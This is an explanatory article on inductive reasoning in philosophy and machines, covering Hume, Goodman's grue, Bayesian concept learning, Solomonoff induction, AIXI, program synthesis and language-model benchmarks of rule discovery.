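# Inductive reasoning in machines, forecasts of human-level AI, and the evidence for and against a near singularity

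## What inductive reasoning is and what would count as a machine doing it

Inductive reasoning is inference from observed cases to a general rule or to unobserved cases. A child who can recognize other dogs after meeting a few has reasoned inductively, and so has a cook who expects the next egg to take as long to boil as the last dozen. The conclusion can be false even when every observation behind it is true. Science and most everyday learning depend on this kind of inference, so whether machines can do it bears on two larger questions. The first is when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people across cognitive work, a milestone most researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is whether AI that can do research would improve AI so quickly that people could no longer foresee or follow the changes, which many writers call a singularity.

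### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually distinguish induction from two other kinds of inference, deduction and abduction. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who coined the term "abduction", illustrated the differences with an example about a bag of beans, which nLab's *abductive reasoning* describes. In deduction, someone knows that every bean in the bag is white and that a handful came from the bag, and concludes that the handful is white. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. In induction, the person knows only that the handful came from the bag and is white, and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. In abduction, the person finds white beans on the table, knows that the bag holds only white beans, and concludes that these came from the bag, since that would explain their colour.

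Induction and abduction both go beyond their premises, and new information can overturn either. The border between them is not very sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), induction rests only on observed frequencies, while abduction also considers what would best explain them. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, might use either to conclude that all elephants are grey, and some philosophers treat induction as a special case of abduction. The difference matters most when the explanation involves something missing from the evidence. A person who finds breadcrumbs, butter and an empty milk carton in the kitchen concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack, without having seen the housemate or having any statistics on how often such leftovers come from a midnight snack.

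### Why every learner needs a bias

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have. He allowed two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, like those in geometry, would have to show that the opposite is contradictory, but we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. The other kind, an argument from experience, is that the future has resembled the past before, so it will again. Hume called this "going in a circle", because it assumes that past experience is a guide to the future, which is what needed proving.

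The missing assumption is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls it the Uniformity Principle and surveys attempts to justify it or do without it. Kant held that pure reasoning can establish some substantive truths about the world, including truths about causation. Others have tried to prove only that the next loaf will very probably nourish. None of these replies has won general agreement. Hume never suggested that people should stop drawing such inferences. He attributed them to custom, a habit of mind that repeated experience produces. An engineer can build such a habit into a machine without first proving that it is justified.

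However, the twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "expect more of the same" doesn't specify what to expect, because any set of observations is "the same" in many respects at once. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it, uses the invented word "grue". Given some future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give contradictory predictions for the first emerald examined after t.

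Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" would be the word that mentions a date. Because the two vocabularies are symmetric in this way, no test of grammar or logic can pick the right one. Goodman's own solution was that people project "green" because they have a long record of projecting it, which he called entrenchment. Like Hume's appeal to custom, this describes what people do without proving that they are right to do it. The philosopher Chris Swoyer (2003) concludes more generally that any inductive learner, from a child learning a language to an archaeologist, needs some way to restrict the hypotheses it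 considers.

In computer science, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. By the "no free lunch" theorem, in the form given in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), every learning method gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible problems of sorting things into two classes.

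The computer scientist Kevin Murphy shows why in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*, using a small example with two binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be pictured as two switches, and the output as a lamp whose state depends on them in some unknown way. The switches have four possible settings, so there are 16 possible rules for the lamp. If the learner tries one setting and finds the lamp off, that eliminates eight rules. Of the eight that remain, four have the lamp on at any given untried setting and four have it off, so the learner still knows nothing about the untried settings. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the count for any number of inputs and labels, and the result is the same. A learner that begins by treating every possible rule as equally likely can memorise its data but cannot generalise from it. *What is important about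 the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains a related result, that for any two methods, the problems on which one does better are balanced by problems on which it does worse, once they are weighted by the size of the difference.

The theorem covers "all possible problems", but nearly all of these are patternless, and the problems people care about are not a random sample of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that inductive learning can be proved to work given some general bias towards simple, structured worlds. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs, is the best-known attempt to make such a bias exact. An essay in Glass Bead objects that writing a preference for simplicity into a formula does nothing to solve Hume's problem. That seems right as philosophy, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a learner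 that succeeds. The theorem does rule out a learner that would succeed in every conceivable world, so any learner's success depends partly on how well its bias fits the world it is in.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised a small game that shows every part of induction. A hidden rule accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees a few accepted numbers and must judge which others the rule would accept.

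Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to fit the same rule as the examples. When the only example was 16, their ratings were vague, with 8 a little more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. Yet the four numbers do not imply that rule, since "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32 or 4" fit them equally well.

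Tenenbaum's model of what people were doing uses Bayes' rule, under which the credibility of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior is the hypothesis's credibility before the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true. The likelihood is easy to work out if the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that fit the hypothesis. There are six powers of two up to 100 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so under the powers-of-two hypothesis each example had a 1 in 6 chance of being drawn. There are 50 even numbers, so under the even-numbers hypothesis the chance was 1 in 50.

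| Rule | Members up to 100 | Chance of drawing 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Powers of two except 32 or 4 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The ratio between the first two rows is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. After the single example 16 it was only about 8 to 1, and each further example multiplied it by about 8. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, by which smaller rules that fit the examples are favoured over larger ones by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence that all four draws happened to be powers of two.

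The bottom half of the table shows why likelihood alone is not enough to choose a rule. The contrived rules have higher likelihoods than "powers of two", by about 2 to 1 and 5 to 1, because they exclude numbers missing from the examples, namely 32 and 4. Only the prior can make them less credible than "powers of two". Suppose a learner starts out thinking "powers of two except 32" a hundred times less credible than "powers of two". The evidence roughly doubles its relative credibility, leaving it about 48 times less credible. The prior matters much less for "even numbers". A learner who began by thinking that rule ten times more credible than "powers of two" would end up favoring "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

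Priors also carry background knowledge. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2007) gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 as examples. Most people would accept 400 as another example and doubt 1183 if told that the numbers follow an arithmetic rule, but the same people would probably accept 1183 and doubt 400 if told that they are healthy cholesterol levels. A drawback is that learners with different priors can disagree about the same examples even when neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

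To predict whether a new number belongs, the model averages the predictions of all the hypotheses that fit the examples, weighting each by its credibility. After one example, credibility is spread across many hypotheses and the predictions are vague. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, a single rule has nearly all of it. No neat rule fits 16, 23, 19 and 20, so credibility is spread across many overlapping intervals, and acceptance falls gradually with distance from the examples, as it did among Tenenbaum's subjects. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% for a version that used only the smallest fitting rule.

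The fit is based on only eight subjects, and Tenenbaum himself chose the model's 5,083 hypotheses and the scheme for weighting them. There are 2^100 possible sets of numbers up to 100, so he had ruled out nearly all of them before the program saw an example. The model is good evidence about how to weigh hypotheses that are already given, but a machine that learned for itself would also need a way to get the hypotheses and a sensible prior over them.

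### Four grades of machine induction

Systems that "learn from data" vary enormously in how much of this work they do themselves and how much people have done for them in advance. It helps to sort them into four grades.

1. Predicting from many examples. The machine receives thousands or millions of cases and has to judge the next one of the same sort.
2. Finding a rule from a few examples, as in the number game.
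3. Choosing its own experiments to find a rule. The machine decides what to observe next, and has to work out which observation would tell it most.
4. Forming a new explanatory theory, including one that refers to things nobody had listed as possibilities.

Machines have long done induction under its ordinary definition, which is generalising from known cases to new ones. *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (Creighton, 2018) describes software that learned from existing data and was already filtering email and recommending films. An email filter does induction because it sorts messages that were not in its training data, but it needs a great deal of data. According to Murphy's 2007 lecture slides, most machine-learning methods of the time needed many examples of both dogs and non-dogs to learn what a dog is, while a child can learn from a few dogs and no counterexamples.

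Most recent tests of finding a rule from a few examples involve language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The tests are generally benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI, is a series of puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules. Another, from Sun and Saparov's *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), has more than 2,000 questions about invented categories, so that a model cannot simply remember the answer. A typical question lists several members of a category and a property that each has, and the model must supply the general rule. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, scored above 80% on the simplest version, but scores fell as the relations among categories grew more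 complicated. The models' answers often explained every observation but used more hypotheses than necessary, which a good prior should prevent.

A learner that can choose its own experiments no longer has to wait for a lucky example. In the number game, it could ask about 10, since a yes would rule out "powers of two" and a no would rule out "even numbers". It could also ask about 32 to find out whether that number is an exception, which the four original examples gave no direct evidence about. Children do something similar when they point at an animal, say "dog", and hear that it is a cat. A machine can be good at extracting rules from examples that someone else picked and still be poor at choosing experiments, so a high score at the second grade is weak evidence about the third.

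The fourth grade is full abduction, in which the reasoner has to come up with an explanation that isn't already on a list. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. More records of its past positions would have described the deviation better without explaining it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet that nobody had seen, and astronomers soon found Neptune. In the number game, by contrast, the right answer was on the list from the beginning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a reasoner who picks the best explanation available may only be picking "the best of a bad lot". People still disagree about whether machines can come up with a missing explanation or only recombine what people have already written down.

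The date for "machines that reason inductively" therefore depends on the grade, and people who seem to disagree about the date may have different grades in mind. Creighton's article, for example, opens by describing machine learning as nearly everywhere already. Its subject, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, thought that machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years, and that in twenty or thirty they would probably have built up a young adult's knowledge. These claims are consistent because they concern different kinds of learning machine, one that existed before 2018 and another expected between about 2038 and 2048.

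Forecasts for the harder milestones are usually medians. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. A single forecaster's median is the date by which that person thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Two people can share a median of 2040 even if one thinks 2030 is quite possible and the other thinks it very unlikely, so the spread around a median matters as well as the date. Interpreting either requires knowing how the forecaster defines the milestone.

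## How induction has been formalised and built

Tenenbaum supplied the hypotheses for his model of the number game and the prior credibility of each. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff had proposed a way to get both for any subject. In his scheme, called Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that could have produced the data, and shorter programs start out more credible than longer ones. No computer can carry out the scheme in full, so people who build learning machines keep some parts of it and give up others.

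### A small program search

A toy language, for example, might have three operations on a list of numbers: reverse the list, sort it from smallest to largest, and drop its first number. A program is a series of these steps. Suppose a hidden program has turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, and a learner has to predict what the same program will do to 5, 9, 4, 7.

The learner runs all 39 programs of one, two or three steps on 3, 1, 2, and only three of them produce 2, 1. Suppose that each operation takes two bits to write, as does a marker for the end of the program. A two-step program is then 6 bits long and a three-step program 8 bits. The learner gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, which is 1/64 for 6 bits and 1/256 for 8.

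| Program | Length | Share of the weight | Result for 5, 9, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop first, reverse | 6 bits | 67% | 7, 4, 9 |
| Drop first, sort, reverse | 8 bits | 17% | 9, 7, 4 |
| Sort, reverse, drop first | 8 bits | 17% | 7, 5, 4 |

The learner's best guess is 7, 4, 9, with a probability of two in three. If the true answer is 7, 5, 4, only the program in the bottom row fits, which puts the numbers in descending order and removes the largest. The shortest program is then wrong, but the learner had kept the right one as a candidate. Nobody had to write down "remove the largest" as a hypothesis, because the learner could form it by combining simpler steps. The language's designer still had to choose the three operations, and a different choice could have changed the programs' lengths. If the language had included "sort from largest to smallest" as a single operation, the right program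 would have been as short as the one the learner first favoured.

### Solomonoff induction step by step

Solomonoff's scheme works the same way, but its programs are written in a language that can express any computation. They run on a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can simulate any other computer. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next bit.

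1. List every possible program.
2. Keep those whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits.
4. Take a weighted vote. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next.

In symbols, if x is the data so far, x0 and x1 are its two possible continuations, and p is a program:

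M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all p whose output begins with x

Probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose the data are 01010101. One program prints 01 over and over, and another prints 01010101 followed by only 1s. If the second program is 10 bits longer, the first gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024 in 1,025.

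*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* derives the weights, which favour shorter programs, from treating all programs equally. Suppose every string of 100 bits is an equally likely program. If a program needs only the first 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 of the strings amount to that same program. A program that needs 30 bits accounts for only 2^70 of them, so the shorter program has 1,024 times as many copies. The scheme also follows both Epicurus, who recommended keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, who recommended preferring the simplest, although their advice seems to conflict.

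### What the error bound guarantees

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor makes only a limited amount of error, however long the sequence. Imagine a source that produces each bit with some probability, which a program could calculate. The complexity of the source, K, is the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and square it. For binary data, as Hutter (2000) writes it in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, the expected total of these squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most

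(ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35 × K,

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the source.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the predictor can expect to be that far off no more than about 35,000 times, even over trillions of predictions. Solomonoff pointed out in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit and would eventually exceed the bound. The predictor needs to know only that a program could describe the source.

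The bound is most useful for long sequences from simple sources. A source with a million-bit program could cause hundreds of thousands of units of error before the predictor learned the pattern, but a bound that takes account of past data can be much tighter. The *Treatise* gives the example of a source that repeats a million-bit image. After the first image, a very short program can predict the rest by copying it, so few errors remain. The bound loosens when the subject changes. Solomonoff imagined a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then gets questions about linguistics. A source that can answer both has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the bound allows a new series of errors.

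The guarantees are also weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. For example, a sequence may repeat every bit, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while nothing computable governs which pair comes next. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns to copy the first bit of each pair, but according to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026), the limit on its total squared error for such patterns grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. If a k-bit program instead determines the whole sequence, the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69 × k.

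Another guarantee makes no assumption about the source of the data. It uses log loss, a score that adds 1 bit to a predictor's loss when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8 and so on. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that a weighted mixture of predictors can never do much worse than any of its members. If a member starts with a tenth of the weight, the mixture's total loss can never exceed that member's by more than 3.32 bits, because 2^3.32 is about 10.

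### Why no computer can run it

The problem starts at step 2, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. We can therefore never be certain that the list of surviving programs is complete.

No algorithm, however clever, can learn every computable pattern, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of bits in which the next bit is always the one the predictor rates less likely. If it assigns 1 a probability of 70%, the next bit is 0. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing the opposite bit. Yet the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above 50%, however much of the sequence it receives. Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable pattern only because it isn't computable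 itself.

A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The approximations converge to the right values, but nobody can tell how close they are at any point, and more computing can temporarily make them worse. Sterkenburg adds that getting an actual prediction requires a rule for when to stop. If a computer can follow the rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

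*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no short, elegant algorithm can come close to the ideal, even with unlimited data and computing time, because very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex. The *Treatise* compares approximating the ideal to playing chess, where searching every line is out of reach but Deep Blue's approximation was good enough to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is a fair defence of aiming for the ideal, but a successful approximation must owe its success partly to what its builders put in or what it has already learned.

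### Does simplicity depend on the language?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a version of Goodman's "grue" problem for programs. Suppose the data are ten 0s in a row. In a language such as Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so another 0 looks likely. But someone could design an equally powerful language that has a single command for "ten 0s, then 1s forever" and needs a long program to print only 0s. A Solomonoff predictor using that language would expect a 1. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome". We can't use program length to choose between the languages, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

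The classic reply is that the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. A universal language can run programs written in any other if they come with an interpreter, a program that translates them. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, the shortest program for any string is at most 500 bits longer in the first language than in the second. With enough data, predictors based on different languages will almost certainly converge. But the amount of data needed has no upper limit that holds for every language, so this convergence gives no reason to expect another 0 after ten 0s, or after ten million.

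In the *Treatise*, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter offer two further replies. The first is that gruesome languages are unnatural, because a long string hidden behind a short command reappears when someone translates the program into the basic instructions of a real computer. They admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The second reply is to put existing knowledge, even all of science, before the new data. The sequence is then long from the start, so the choice of language matters much less. Solomonoff went further and treated the language as the proper place for prior knowledge. A researcher who expects a concept to be useful can give it a short code.

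Neth mainly argues that the reply about convergence works only for the ideal predictor. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed ever to agree, and the same evidence can even drive them towards complete disagreement. Sterkenburg doubts that the predictor's success depends on its preference for simplicity. The proof that it learns every computable pattern requires only that every hypothesis start with some weight, and would still hold if long programs got more weight than some short ones.

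The objection shows that simplicity isn't a neutral reason for belief but, like Hume's problem, it doesn't stop anyone from building a learner. The starting weights still determine how quickly a learner finds a pattern, so choosing a language is one way of choosing an inductive bias. Much of the practical work is finding a good bias.

### AIXI: adding action

Hutter's AIXI, another uncomputable ideal, extends Solomonoff's predictor by also choosing actions. Its data are the history of its own actions and the observations and rewards that followed. For each available action, AIXI works out what every program consistent with that history predicts would happen next, including after its own later choices. It weights those predictions as Solomonoff did and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

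In an unfamiliar video game, for example, the programs would be possible versions of the game's rules. Pressing an unknown button might be worth a small loss now if the result would distinguish between rules that require different play later. AIXI is therefore an ideal for choosing experiments as well as for learning from given examples. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a definition of intelligence under which AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Its choices, however, depend on the reference machine.

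MC-AIXI-CTW approximates AIXI by considering only context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next symbol from the last few. The number of possible trees grows very rapidly with their depth, but a method called context tree weighting computes the exact weighted average over all of them with a single data structure. The agent then samples possible futures to choose an action. Using only context trees makes it faster, but it cannot represent a rule that depends on anything further back than its trees reach.

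### Searching for programs and rules

**Levin search**, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, divides computing time among programs the way Solomonoff divided credibility. In each round, a program n bits long gets 2^-n of the time budget. If no program solves the problem, the budget doubles for the next round. Because each program's time is limited, one that runs forever cannot hold up the search. Özkural (2013) explains in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* that finding an n-bit solution takes at most 2 × 2^n times as long as running it. That is about two million times as long for a 20-bit solution, but on the order of 2^400 times for a 400-bit one, which is impractical. Levin search will find a solution if one exists and the searcher can recognise it, but it normally stops at the first one instead of weighing all of them.

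The search takes less time if the machine can reuse earlier solutions. Özkural's system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds when it had to start afresh on each. When asked for a program that raises a number to the fourth power, it found one that defines squaring and applies it twice, and reuse made this search 272 times faster. Reuse changes the language as the machine learns, because a useful piece of program becomes shorter to write.

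**Minimum description length.** The learner picks the hypothesis that minimises the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. Suppose wet and dry days alternate for 100 days, with three exceptions. Listing the days takes 100 bits. Stating the rule might take 10 bits, the number of exceptions 4, and the position of each exception 7, for a total of 35. A more elaborate rule that covered the exceptions too would be chosen only if it took fewer than 25 extra bits. The method therefore tolerates noise and discourages contrived rules, and it becomes computable once the user restricts the kinds of description allowed. However, it drops the weighted vote. In the list puzzle it would have chosen "drop first, reverse" after one example, without showing that the other two programs together had a third of the weight.

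Even ordinary file-compression software can roughly measure description length. Two files are similar if having one makes the other much easier to compress. The *Treatise* reports that researchers used this idea to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA and to build a family tree of more than 50 languages.

**Inductive logic programming** looks for logical rules that, together with known facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the known facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal, and the examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cal but not of Bob. The search can start from the overly general rule that any X is a grandparent of any Z. Adding the condition "X is a parent of some Y" still lets in Ann and Bob. Adding "and that Y is a parent of Z" excludes them and keeps Ann and Cal, which gives the rule for grandparents.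 The learned rules are readable, and the method needs few examples and uses background knowledge directly. But the basic method can only find rules that its vocabulary can express, and one mislabelled example may eliminate the right rule.

**Program synthesis.** The list puzzle was a small case of program synthesis, which searches for a program that meets a specification, often a set of inputs and outputs. The main difficulty is the number of candidates. With three operations there are about 3.5 billion programs of 20 steps, and with 50 operations there are nearly 10^17 programs of 10 steps. To reduce the search, designers choose a language suited to the task and discard duplicates. For example, sorting a list twice does the same as sorting it once, so the search can skip every program that sorts twice in a row. Designers can also train a neural network to predict which operations are worth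 trying. These methods make the search much faster, and any program it finds has passed an exact check on the examples. But the search becomes less general, because it can miss a rule that is long in the chosen language or that the network rates as unlikely.

**Bayesian program learning.** Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used this method in 2015 to build a system that learns a new handwritten character from a single example. Each hypothesis is a program that draws a character stroke by stroke, with some random variation for handwriting. The system first learns from many alphabets what strokes look like and how they usually join. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could plausibly have drawn it, and can then recognise or draw further versions. One example is enough because its prior comes from this training and not just from program length. The training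 covers only pen strokes, so the system would not help with the list puzzle.

### How neural networks do induction

A neural network starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a list of programs. The parameters turn an input into an output, and training changes them little by little to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, the usual measure of error is log loss on the next piece of text, which is also the number of bits needed to encode that text using the model's predictions. Lowering the loss therefore means compressing the text better. A model that has learned how addition works can encode millions of different sums using few bits each, while one that has memorised particular sums needs extra bits for every new one.

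*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes a model trained on sequences from many different tasks. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss starts by weighting the tasks by how common they are in training. As it reads a sequence, it shifts the weight to the tasks that fit what it has read. The model can therefore adapt to a few examples of a new problem in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Most of the computation needed for inference happens during training, so each new problem takes little more. If the training tasks came from random programs, with shorter programs more common, the best predictor would be Solomonoff's weighted vote. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in 2024 to approximate it by training networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time.

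Real models only approximate the best predictor, and Li and Teng show that the extra error this can cause on a task depends on how common the task is in training. Suppose a model's average loss over whole sequences is 0.01 bits above the minimum, and a task makes up a millionth of the training mix. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that task is on the order of 20, but the approximate model's can be on the order of 10,000. This could happen if the model predicts perfectly except after one very rare opening, after which it guesses at random. Its average loss hardly changes, but it fails badly at the task that always begins with that opening. Averaged over all tasks in their training proportions, the extra error is only on the order of 0.01. A model can therefore have excellent average scores and still fail at unusual problems, and adding training data for rare but important tasks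 should help.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff. They argue that next-word training fits whatever probabilities the data supply, and that nothing in it gives shorter programs more weight. They tested 26 language models on strings of digits, and every model fell more than 3.32 bits behind a simple method based on counting. A mixture that gave the counting method a tenth of its weight could not fall that far behind. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and the best three later levelled off at a deficit that is possible for a mixture with less weight on counting. The theoretical point seems right, but it is compatible with Li and Teng's result. Training produces a weighted vote over the tasks in the data, and human text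 is not a random sample of programs.

Developers can also keep training a model while it works on a problem, which they call test-time training. For a grid puzzle with three solved examples, the software might make rotated and recoloured copies of the examples, briefly train the model to predict each example from the others, and then run it on the unsolved grid. Afterwards, the software discards the changes to the model's parameters. Unlike in-context learning, this method lets the parameters adapt to an unfamiliar rule. It takes more computing for every problem, and with so few examples the model may learn something that fits them by accident. The choice of copies is also an inductive bias. Rotating the examples assumes that the rule works the same way in every direction, which would mislead the model if the rule were "everything falls to the bottom".

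A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can search for a rule more explicitly. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes rules in plain words and translates them into Python programs, which a computer then checks against the examples. In the list puzzle, the model might first propose "drop the first number and reverse the rest". The program would pass on 3, 1, 2 but give 7, 4, 9 for the second list, where the right answer is 7, 5, 4. Given the mismatch, the model could try a rule about the largest number instead. Zenil and colleagues want machines to do this kind of explicit building and testing. They regard the leading models, Fable and Astra, as better candidates for higher forms of induction because those models include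 some of it.

Having a network propose rules and then testing them avoids most of the computation that blind search needs, because the network starts with rules similar to those it was trained on. The test is exact, unlike the network's guesses. But the procedure usually ends with one rule that passes and no record of how credible the alternatives were. Zhang and colleagues try to train models to represent that uncertainty directly. They had a language model invent more than 10,000 situations, such as a series of matches in which a usually strong player loses once, and write a probabilistic program for each. Running a program gave a probability distribution over the answers to questions such as how strong the player is, and they trained smaller models to reproduce the whole distribution. Before this training, one of the models tended to concentrate its probability on round numbers such as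 multiples of ten. Afterwards its answers were closer to the calculated ones, including for situations with a structure that was not in the training data.

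## What tests of rule discovery have shown

Researchers test whether a language model can discover a rule by hiding an unfamiliar one in a set of examples and asking the model to state it or act on it. Small laboratory studies show in some detail how models go wrong, although companies have since replaced nearly all the models tested. The ARC-AGI puzzles and games provide a longer record. On the newest version, the best models' scores rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in December.

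### When step-by-step reasoning made induction worse

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) added invented rules to chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. One chess piece, for example, moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each model had to work out the rules from a short record of legal play, typically 10 to 12 moves in chess.

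Four of the eight models were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and the other four, including GPT-4o, answered directly. Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On the invented rules, the reasoning models did worse than the others in all four games. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 found one of the chess rules in 55% to 65% of cases, while their reasoning counterparts found it in fewer than 25%.

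The researchers then examined the failed reasoning of three models. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. It accounted for 40% to 61% of the errors, depending on the game and the model. Sometimes a model generalised from very few moves, or made up a constraint that no move supported. Later steps built on the mistake.

Jin and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. Suppose a model starts with some error in its belief about the rule, and each step of reasoning asks a question and adjusts the belief. The step multiplies the remaining error by

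1 − γα

and adds some random noise. Here γ is how far the model lets the step change its belief, and α is how relevant the question was, from −1 to 1. If γ is 0.5, a perfectly relevant question halves the error and an irrelevant one leaves it as it was. A misleading question with an α of −0.5 makes the error a quarter larger, and ten of those in a row would make it about nine times as large. More steps therefore help only if most of them are on target.

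Three changes to the prompts helped. The first was a template that made the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases. The second was a set of worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and the third was a limit on the length of the reasoning. With all three, accuracy on several of the invented chess and dice rules rose by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models overtook the other models in most games. The reasoning models' earlier errors seem to have come from unchecked reasoning rather than from reasoning itself.

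The study also compared different models, rather than the same model with and without reasoning. Two of the reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so size may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested, also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the study is more useful as a description of how reasoning can fail than as a guide to what current models can do.

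### Explanations that work and explanations that are simple

A model can find rules that fit every observation and still miss the ones a person would want. Sun and Saparov measured the two separately in their questions about invented categories. In one of the easier questions, Amy, Pamela, Barbara, Edward and Debra are "dalpists", and all dalpists are liquid, moderate and brown. The model then learns that

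- Barbara, Edward and Debra are rainy
- Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "rompuses"
- Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown.

Three hypotheses explain all nine observations: dalpists are rainy, dalpists are rompuses, and Jerry is a dalpist. The first two are inductions. The third is an abduction, and it also helps explain why Jerry is a rompus.

A model could instead explain the observation "Barbara is rainy" by simply repeating it. Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains every observation, and as strongly correct only if it matches the simplest set of hypotheses. They also give each answer a quality score, which is the average number of times its hypotheses help to explain an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses that each help to explain three observations. Another valid answer has five hypotheses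 that help to explain two observations each on average, so it scores two thirds. When three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three answers to each of 100 such questions, the quality score agreed with the majority 79% of the time.

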